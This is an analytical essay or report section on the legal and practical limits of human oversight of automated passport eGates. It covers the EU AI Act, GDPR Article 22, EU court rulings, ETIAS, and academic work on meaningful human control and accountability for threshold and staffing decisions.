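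According to the government's *e-Passport Gate Guidance*, a visitor who uses the gate receives leave automatically, without a stamp or a written notice. She may stay for six months but may not work or claim public funds. Under an older route in *The Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) Order 2000*, an officer must first authorise the individual to use the gates. Article 8B removes that step for whole nationalities.

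The conditions in article 8B, headed *Further provision as to automatic grant of leave*, include the traveller's nationality, passport and age, all of which the gate can check. The traveller must also be "seeking to enter" as a visitor, or for certain planned healthcare, and the gate cannot check her purpose. This is why the creative workers who need a stamp can get through a gate and end up with visitor's leave, which is the wrong permission for what they came to do.

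Under Article 8B, an automated gate can grant leave to enter but cannot refuse it. The Immigration Act 1971 requires an immigration officer to make any refusal, and to do so in writing. British and Schengen law are therefore similar on refusals and differ more on admissions. Under the Schengen rules, a border guard authorises entry, whereas British law allows a person to be admitted without an officer having considered the case.

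The British version describes a working gate more accurately. Its drawback is that the permission is valid even if the monitoring officer was not paying attention. Her duty to watch and override comes from Home Office procedures, which the department can change more easily than legislation.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act would add

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about how people should oversee machines. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which it lists by use in an appendix called Annex III. Under Article 14, the supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

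- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

The first and third abilities would give eGate officers a good argument for seeing more than a green tick. The guards in Copenhagen who found that faces were passing with lower scores could have argued that they were entitled to know what the new threshold meant. The fourth ability is almost exactly operator override. The fifth would require a way to stop a gate without letting the people inside walk out.

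Awareness of automation bias is probably the least useful of the five. Fysh and Bindemann warned students to check each pair carefully, but the students still followed many of the wrong labels. A supplier could meet this part of Article 14 with a paragraph in the training manual, but designing the screen so that the officer judges the face first might do more good.

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) also requires the organisation using the system, here the border force, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer without a radio who has been at the screen for nearly two hours arguably lacks support. But neither article limits how long an officer may work at the screen or sets a detection rate, so an inspector would have to argue from general words such as "effectively" and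 "necessary".

### Most ordinary eGates probably fall outside

All this applies only if the gate is high-risk, and two exceptions in Annex III probably take the ordinary eGate off the list.

The biometrics part of the annex covers remote biometric identification. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is verification, such as the face match at an ordinary eGate. The border-control part covers systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people, but excludes the verification of travel documents.

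The second exception fits the chip check better than the face match, but the case for applying it to both seems somewhat stronger than the case against. Comparing the holder with the photograph is part of how officers have always checked passports, and the legislators had already decided that one-to-one verification was less worrying than a search. On the other side, one could argue that a gate "recognises" the traveller and that a face isn't a travel document. The two exceptions also appear in different parts of the annex, so a court could disagree with the broader reading.

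The next table applies this reasoning to different functions, assuming that the software counts as AI.

| What the system does | Probably high-risk? | Two-person rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the passport and its chip | No | No |
| Compares the traveller with her passport photograph | No, though the wording leaves some doubt | No |
| Searches a gallery for a traveller who walks up to the camera | Yes, as identification at a border | Probably not |
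| Searches for people who merely walk past a camera | Yes, as remote identification | Yes, unless a law exempts border control |
| Assesses the risk that a traveller poses | Yes | No |

Article 14 also contains the two-person rule: nobody may act on an identification by a remote system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If seven busy gates have 20-second passages and each comparison takes five seconds, as assumed earlier, the double check would take 210 seconds of officers' time every minute, which is full-time work for three and a half officers.

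The rule doesn't apply in border control, policing, migration or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Only legislators can make that exception, so a border force can't waive the rule when its hall is crowded. The rule also may not cover gates that search a gallery, because the Act defines remote identification as working without the person's active involvement, and a traveller who stops and looks into the camera is arguably actively involved.

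Britain's contactless gates are outside the Act because Britain has left the EU. If a Schengen country bought the same gates, it would probably have to treat them as high-risk. Some existing European equipment may also be high-risk, because the Code requires the kiosks that pre-register visitors to search the Entry/Exit System for an earlier file. A single kiosk can therefore perform both verification, which is probably exempt from the Act's main duties, and identification, which is probably subject to them.

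A border force using an exempt gate still has one relevant duty. Like everyone who uses AI systems at work, it must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), make clear that employers needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge. For the officer at an ordinary gate, this duty is much weaker than the requirements of Article 14.

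### Waiting until 2027 or 2030

The same amendments, which the European Union adopted in July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. They did not change Article 14 or Annex III itself. A system already in use by that date normally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

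The EU's large databases, including the Schengen Information System and the Entry/Exit System, have even longer to comply. Under Article 111 of the *EU AI Act*, AI components of these databases that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030. If an officer has to act on a doubtful search result before then, the supplier of the search software may have no obligation under Article 14 to help her understand it.

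The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reported that they had been due in February. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft makes clear that a system can be high-risk even with human involvement, because classification depends on its intended purpose. A border force therefore couldn't take a gallery search off the high-risk list by having an officer oversee it. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, so the classification of the face match could still be disputed even after a final version is published.

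### Decisions by a machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives travellers a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. A law can authorise such decisions if it protects the traveller's rights and interests. Those based on biometric data also need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

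A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers the police and other authorities when they process data to prevent or prosecute crime. Its Article 11 bans fully automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and gives the person at least the right to human intervention.

Which law applies depends on why the authority is using the data, so one passage through a gate can involve two laws. The GDPR normally governs a check on whether a visitor may enter. If a database hit leads police to arrest the visitor for a crime, the Law Enforcement Directive governs that use of the data.

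The difference in wording matters for admissions because the GDPR covers legal effects of any kind, so it could cover a gate that lets someone in. The directive's reference to legal effects covers only adverse ones. Automated admission can still be lawful under the GDPR, because legislators can authorise it. A traveller who gets through quickly is unlikely to demand that an officer reconsider.

A rejection at the gate is harder to classify. Waiting five minutes because a passport didn't scan is probably not a significant effect, but missing the last train home or spending hours in a controlled waiting area might be. However, an officer normally decides whether to hold the traveller that long, so it also matters how much of that decision was really hers.

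The EU Court's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 concerned a woman who asked a credit-scoring company to explain her score after a lender refused her a loan. The company argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court rejected this argument for cases where the lender draws strongly on the score, because otherwise the company, which held the information, could deny having decided anything, and the lender could say that its own employee had made the decision.

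A border force could face the same argument if its officers refused travellers because of a failed face match without examining them, since the failed match would in effect be the decision. An officer who questions the traveller, compares the photographs and writes down her own reasons is in a much safer position. The Canadian officers who overruled about six in ten referrals were evidently not drawing strongly on the machine's result, though this does not show that their judgement was good.

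Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules are generally looser, but keep tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone. Such decisions generally need either explicit consent or a legal or contractual basis together with a substantial public interest. People must also be able to learn about a significant automated decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

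When a British gate grants leave to a visitor, the monitoring officer has usually done nothing about that visitor specifically. That is hard to call meaningful involvement, even if the officer was watching the screen conscientiously. A better defence of the gate is that the Order authorises automated admission, but the Home Office would then have to rely on a substantial public interest in using people's faces. The Act also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a government could settle the question without changing how anyone works.

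### When only some people reach a human

Article 22 seems to assume one decision about one person, but a border check has several stages. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) identifies five complications in systems where people and machines handle different stages. The paper doesn't discuss eGates, but all five arise there.

A process can involve plenty of human input overall but none for some of the people in it. In the earlier example of 100,000 travellers, no one would have made an individual decision for about 95,000 of them, however skilled the referrals officers were. Article 22 gives a right to each person, so it seems better to assess human involvement separately for each traveller.

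They also ask whether an effect must actually occur to be significant, or only be possible. A gate that admits a traveller could have stopped her, which would have mattered a great deal to her. If possible effects count, Article 22 covers every passage; otherwise, it mainly covers the people turned away, who are about to meet an officer anyway.

It may be unclear where in the process the decision lies. At a border, it could be the choice of threshold, the face match, the opening of the door or the officer's refusal. An early automated stage can also rule out later outcomes. If a gate accepts a traveller, for example, the referrals officer never sees her. Focusing on the last step can distract from earlier ones. A lawyer who examined only how officers at Luton treated EU nationals would miss the outdated records that had sent them to the desk.

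Binns and Veale doubt that courts and regulators can interpret the rules on solely automated decisions clearly, fairly and consistently for systems like these. Their analysis suggests that these rules are poorly suited to preventing false accepts at eGates. Even on the broadest reading, the rules protect the person the decision is about, and an impostor whom the gate accepts has no reason to request human review.

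### What the Court demands of a review

The law offers much more to a person whom a machine has flagged. The most detailed guidance comes from *Ligue des droits humains*, a June 2022 judgment of the EU Court. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the national law implementing an EU directive on air passengers' booking data. Under the directive, airlines send the data to a police unit, which automatically compares them with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Someone must then review each match individually by non-automated means.

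The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly, partly because the automated processing was so often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of six people it flagged were false positives. A reviewer who confirmed every match would therefore have been wrong most of the time.

The Court required clear rules for reviewers, including objective criteria for judging whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in a serious crime and for checking that the automated processing is not discriminatory. The unit must document its reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful. If the reviewer's result differs from the automated one, the authorities must, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's.

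The judgment also rules out self-learning systems that could change the screening criteria or their weighting without human intervention. The Court worried, among other things, that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had flagged someone, which would make it hard for that person to challenge the result. A person must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court.

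These requirements concern screening for serious crime, so they don't automatically govern the referrals desk at an eGate, and a 2022 EU judgment doesn't bind British courts. They are still a useful standard for flagged-case review. An officer would need to know why the gate flagged the traveller, have criteria for clearing them, and record the reasons for accepting or rejecting the machine's result. Tuckett's inspectors found no clearly argued decision in 25 British refusal files, which would fail this standard even if every refusal was correct.

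Such rules can't make the reviewer better at comparing faces, and they take time to follow. When there are about five false alarms for every genuine match, officers can manage a full written assessment of each alert. In the earlier example, with one impostor among 560 referrals, they would write hundreds of assessments of honest people whose photographs had aged. It would be more realistic there for the officer to briefly record the failed check and her own comparison, and to write a fuller decision for anyone she holds or refuses.

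### Human review under ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) applies the same lopsided rule before travel. Visitors who don't need a visa will have to apply online for permission to travel. The system checks each application against security and migration databases, a watchlist, and screening rules that look for combinations of characteristics such as age, nationality and occupation. If it finds nothing, it issues the authorisation automatically.

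If the system finds a possible match, staff in a central unit at Frontex check whether the data relate to the applicant. If the data don't, the system issues the authorisation. If the data do, or if doubts remain, the application goes to officials in a member state for manual processing. When the match comes from the screening rules, the officials must assess the risk individually and may never refuse the application automatically because of the match. A refused applicant receives the reasons and can appeal.

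The reviewers should have more time than an officer at a referrals desk. According to *ETIAS*, a page on the Austrian tourist board's site austria.info, most decisions are expected within minutes and the rest normally within four days. A request for more information can extend this by up to 14 days, or an interview by up to 30. The applicant waits at home, so no queue builds up behind her in an arrivals hall. A large backlog could still put pressure on officials, but not to clear someone within minutes.

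Here too, no official looks at an application that produces no match, so an applicant who gives false answers but has a clean record can receive authorisation automatically. A border guard may still refuse her on arrival, because an authorisation doesn't guarantee entry. But if she passes the checks at an eGate, she could get through both the application and the border check without anyone examining her case.

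For now this is only a design. The EU had planned to start ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026 but dropped that date in August. Gulf News' *ETIAS pushed back again, Europe gives no new launch date* quoted the official website, which described the system as "currently not in operation". *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026) linked the uncertainty to the Entry/Exit System's technical problems and queues, and reported that a start in 2027 looked more likely. *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026) reported that there was still no date in mid-October. Nobody can yet say how often national officials will disagree with the screening rules, or how closely they will examine a case before they agree.

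## Whether these arrangements give meaningful human control

A border force can meet every legal duty described so far and still have officers who almost never change what a gate does. Campaigners and governments worried about a similar problem with autonomous weapons, where a soldier might be formally in charge but only press a button when a light comes on. They demanded "meaningful human control" so that people would remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them.

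The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before anyone had defined it properly. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing, which they think also apply outside warfare.

### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One can check this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers by looking for snow in the background, which was irrelevant to what people cared about, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

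An eGate that opens for honest travellers may therefore still fail the tracking condition, which also depends on whether the gate would have stayed shut for an impostor. The false accept rate partly measures this. The gate does much worse with exploitation, which it doesn't check for. A roving officer might notice exploitation, so it is fairer to apply the condition to the gate and its officers together.

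Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets both requirements. The result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022) describes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

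The same gap could exist in border control. The supplier's engineers may know how often the software mistakes one sister for another but think that deciding whom to admit is the government's job, while the official responsible for the border may have seen only the referral rate.

The two conditions are more permissive than they sound. The system can track the reasons of legislators or designers, which the officer at the screen need not share. A system under meaningful human control can also serve bad ends. If a minister chose a loose threshold to shorten the queues, and understood how many more impostors would get through, the gates could meet both conditions even if voters thought she had chosen badly.

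### Signs of a rubber stamp

It is hard to tell from an arrivals hall whether a system meets these conditions. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, offers more practical signs. He uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is essentially automatic but includes a person who approves its results. An arrangement is more likely to be quasi-automation if the person:

- has little time for the task;
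- lacks the qualifications for it;
- bears heavy legal liability if the system fails;
- gets little support with demanding or distressing work;
- has to adapt to the system, when designers should have adapted it to her;
- cannot see all the relevant information;
- lacks the authority to change the result, or hardly ever does so.

Wagner's concern about the third sign is that an organisation may employ the person mainly to have somebody to blame, although liability could also make that person more careful.

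Wagner's examples include border checks, where police use software to analyse air passengers' booking records, sometimes with social media data bought from private companies. The software estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to a certain group of criminals, and officers choose the probability above which they will check someone. An officer formally decides on each search, but Wagner argues that in practice officers follow every lead, partly because the police use search results, including those from fruitless searches, to calibrate the software. The officers are personally liable for mistakes, while no comparable liability framework covers the software's developers.

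The evidence for this example is rather limited, because Wagner bases the claim that officers don't ignore leads on conversations with people who know the practice. Officers who set the probability also have considerable power over how many people they search, even if they have little power over whether to search a particular passenger.

Wagner also cites a Frontex figure that an EU border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. An officer overseeing automated gates, with the power to override them, could spend that long on each traveller only if she watched a single busy gate. With the 20-second passages assumed earlier, a second gate would leave her ten seconds per traveller. A border force can't give every traveller 12 seconds of an officer's attention and also save many staff.

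The last sign on Wagner's list is difficult to apply to accurate machines. In the earlier example, the gates accepted about 95,000 people, one of whom was an impostor. An officer who monitored the gates perfectly would reverse one face match and agree with all the others, so her record would look almost the same as that of an officer who checked nothing.

Police use of software in Spain shows the same difficulty. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), describes an external audit of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Whether that is too often depends on how often the system was correct.

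Giving officers cases with known answers would be more informative. The EDPS describes a method from X-ray screening called threat image projection, in which software adds fictional threats to the images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. A border force could show its monitoring officers invented travellers whose faces don't match their passports. The exercise would show how many impostors officers miss, even if it didn't help them spot more.

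### Can the officer really disagree?

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a study by Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the officer is trying to prevent harm. The think tank Chatham House, writing about asylum and borders, adds that an officer needs information from sources other than the machine, and that she may have less authority in practice than she has in law. The next table compares the three arrangements on the points that most affect whether an officer can disagree with the system.

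| | Operator override | Flagged-case review | Takeover after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About three seconds per traveller at seven busy gates | Usually enough to ask questions, less when queues are long | Enough for each traveller, while the queue grows |
| Information | Images on a screen, often without a score, and no alert for a false accept | The traveller, the passport, the failed check and the records | The traveller and passport, but perhaps no live records |
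| Authority | Can stop anyone and, in some systems, admit a rejected traveller | Can admit, but in Britain needs a senior officer's approval to refuse | The same as at an ordinary desk |
| Freedom from penalty | Unclear | Some officers report pressure to admit | Unclear, but long queues probably create pressure |

Under operator override, the officer has the authority to disagree with the gate but often lacks the time and information to do so. The EDPS lists as a mistaken assumption the idea that an automated system will hand control to a person when it meets a case it can't handle. When the gate falsely accepts a traveller, it doesn't hand the case to the officer, so the gate and officer together are poor at detecting a calm impostor who resembles the photograph.

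The monitoring officer may get the blame anyway. Chiodo and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, so that a faulty system can stay in use. In the Uber crash described earlier, the employee in the driving seat faced criminal and civil liability, despite allegations that the technology was flawed and the company's safety culture was poor. If an impostor went on to commit a serious crime, investigators could easily find out who was logged in at the monitoring terminal, but it might take them much longer to learn who had decided that one officer should watch ten gates.

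A referrals officer is in a far better position, at least with the travellers who reach her. She can respond to reasons that no designer foresaw, such as a believable explanation for a torn passport, and her decision is attributed to her by name. However, she may not be free to disagree with her managers. The EDPS describes Polish job centres where advisers could override a program that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. British border officers described the opposite pressure, to admit people they wanted to examine. An officer who clears flagged travellers quickly may therefore seem to be judging independently of the machine when she is yielding to pressure to keep the queue moving.

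During a breakdown, officers again make every decision themselves, but they depend on staff, desks and data that others have provided. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar problem with pilots, who should check beforehand that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do, and may be responsible for an accident if they didn't check. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if the engineers or inspectors failed in their work, the responsibility traces back to them. A border officer has even less chance to check, because she can't tell at the start of a shift whether the emergency laptops hold a recent watchlist. If she admits a wanted person during an outage, most of the responsibility should probably fall on whoever prepared the fallback.

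### The case for automation by default

Supporters of automation think this concern with the individual officer is misplaced. Peter Sutcliffe leads border technology at the IT vendor Fujitsu, so he has a commercial interest in automation. He argues in *Securing the Border of the Future* that automated control should be the default, with officers handling only the few cases where technology can't resolve an anomaly or reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

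Sutcliffe calls a return to fully manual borders "inconceivable", because queues would last for hours and transport operators would have to cut routes. A rough calculation suggests that it would be possible, but would take a lot of money and space. At 45 seconds each, Britain's 132 million arrivals in 2023 would take 1.65 million hours of officers' time, or about 1,100 officers if each spends 1,500 hours a year at a desk. Because passengers arrive in waves, the real number would be several times higher, and airports would have to find room for the desks. Sutcliffe is surely right that it couldn't be done with existing halls and staff.

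He also expects automation to achieve consistently higher levels of detection. A gate applies the same threshold throughout a shift, whereas officers vary widely in how well they match faces. In experiments, people helped by a machine were less accurate than the machine alone, so an officer who overrode the gate more often might make its results worse.

Sutcliffe wants to keep officers. He values their ability to observe and question people, and wants to build some of this skill into the next generation of technology so that officers can move to more demanding work. He also admits that automation has left them less time to assess risks and ask questions, and has unintentionally created "capability gaps". In support, he cites the British chief inspector's conclusion that "the protection of the border is neither effective nor efficient". Vendors rarely concede this much, though he also proposes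 more technology to close the gaps.

A more cautious version would automate only favourable decisions. Chatham House reports that the Canadian and Australian immigration authorities have explored this for visa applications, reasoning that a system that never refuses anyone gives nobody grounds for a legal challenge. eGates already work roughly this way, but nobody reviews mistaken admissions. Chatham House also warns that intermediate steps, such as sorting cases, can themselves do harm.

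### When oversight becomes an excuse

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025), told the *Financial Times* that human oversight of algorithms doesn't always work, because the overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. More broadly, he argues that people can't do what policies requiring such oversight expect of them, yet these policies make it easier for governments to adopt doubtful systems. People feel safer because a person is watching, and the agency and its supplier can blame that person when something goes wrong.

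The EDPS similarly argues that an organisation that expects its staff to catch errors may see less need to find and fix them before it starts using a system. It also doubts that staff will always want to catch them. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts, employees were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices. Many approved them without a proper check because managers had set targets for the number issued. In an EU study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, participants were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. A border force that judges its managers mainly by waiting times is likely to put similar pressure on its officers.

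Human oversight may become harder as automated systems improve. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes how people who supervise a reliable system tend to become complacent, over-reliant or "unduly diffident".

A supporter of automation can accept nearly all of this criticism and draw the opposite conclusion, that people's poor supervision is hardly a reason to give them more of the work. None of the criticism shows that an officer at a desk would catch more impostors than a good gate. The EDPS partly agrees, since it treats oversight as one safeguard among several and wants systems to be accurate and reliable from the outset.

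Critics can still fairly reply that a border force shouldn't then present the officer as the safeguard. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it operated autonomously. For eGates, this would mean justifying each automatic admission by the gate's tested error rates rather than by the presence of someone at a screen. Supporters of automation should have no objection in principle, because their case depends on the gates performing well. But governments would have to reveal more about that performance, at least to an independent inspector.

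The two sides disagree more deeply about what to do with the gaps that Sutcliffe describes. In *Political accountability at the digital border*, Samuel Singler, a criminologist at the University of Essex, warns against treating the limits of border technology as "information gaps" that ever more intrusive systems must close. A camera that supposedly detects bad intentions would be one such system. Putting more officers in the queue is another way to close the gap. It costs money every year but relies on a skill that people have at least sometimes shown.

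Chiodo and colleagues would involve people earlier and more often, with a machine that requests their input several times before it reaches a result. As a simple step in that direction, the gate could pause when a similarity score is just above the threshold and prompt the officer to compare the faces. If this happened to 2% of the 630 travellers who pass through seven busy gates in half an hour, the officer would have about 13 cases and more than two minutes for each. This seems a much better use of her attention than watching everyone, although an impostor with a high score would still get through without her check.

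Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the more often a person and a machine exchange information, the easier the result is to explain, but the harder it is to tell whose contribution caused an error.

### Who answers for the settings

A third view is that the main control has always lain with the people who choose the threshold, write the rules and decide how many staff to employ, rather than with the officer. Their decisions affect every traveller, including those whom no officer examines. Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a related conclusion about the law in *The Right to a Human Decision*. He concludes that this right has failed to achieve any of its various aims, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and suggests that the law should also foster human agency by means other than putting people in the loop.

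Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions allow for this kind of control, since the person who understands the system and answers for it can be a designer or a policymaker. Singler gives an example from Nigeria, where the International Organization for Migration supplied a biometric border system. Some of the organisation's officials argued that the risks outweighed the benefits because the country lacked strong legal protection against discrimination and other abuses, but they lost the argument. Singler concludes that people usually foresee the harms of such systems, even though they may not intend them, and could often have prevented them.

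US immigration officials use a computerised assessment to help decide whether to detain someone before a hearing. According to researchers cited by Chatham House, officials under several administrations adjusted its variables and weights to suit current policy, until the tool in effect could no longer recommend against detention. An officer who read its recommendation conscientiously would have had very little influence over the outcome compared with the officials who changed the weights. The case also shows that strong human control doesn't guarantee fair treatment.

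A minister exercising control from a distance can decide how many false accepts to tolerate but can't notice that a particular girl looks frightened. Many people also share responsibility. In Britain, ministers approve the face-matching threshold, local managers decide how many officers work in the hall, the Home Office maintains the immigration records and a supplier provides the software. When an impostor gets through, each can plausibly blame someone else.

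Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases in which workers developed a fatal cancer after exposure at several employers. Nobody could establish which exposure had caused the cancer, so the courts made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. This approach is attractive for border gates because it would stop the blame from falling on one officer, but the shares would be much harder to work out. A court can count the years a worker spent at each factory, but it has no obvious way to divide responsibility for a false accept between a low threshold and a missing colleague.

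Aviation offers a more practical model. Wagner points to an EU regulation on reporting civil aviation incidents, which calls for a "just culture" in which front-line staff are not punished for mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but can still be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. With the same protection, monitoring officers would have less reason to keep quiet about a person they should have stopped, and managers might learn which staffing levels lead to mistakes.

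Protecting officers doesn't by itself make anyone above them accountable. The EDPS discusses a proposal by Laux for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers may be mistaken or biased. Organisations would have to justify in writing why they use an automated system, rotate the people who oversee it, publish tests of how well the human oversight works, and face legal challenges. The British government's refusal to comment on the performance of its border systems is hard to reconcile with this proposal. Some secrecy about weaknesses is reasonable because impostors could exploit them, but a government could give the full results to an inspector and publish a summary.

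Chatham House cites the UN human rights office, which says that states relying on private companies for public services must be able to oversee them and demand accuracy. If a state isn't satisfied that it can reduce the risks to people's rights, it shouldn't use the company. A border force that has never seen the company's error rates can't judge whether it can reduce those risks.

A minister's approval of a threshold therefore isn't enough to meet the tracing condition. The minister, or an official who answers to her, would need to know roughly how many impostors the gates accept at that setting and how many of those the officers then stop. Somebody would first have to measure the second number.
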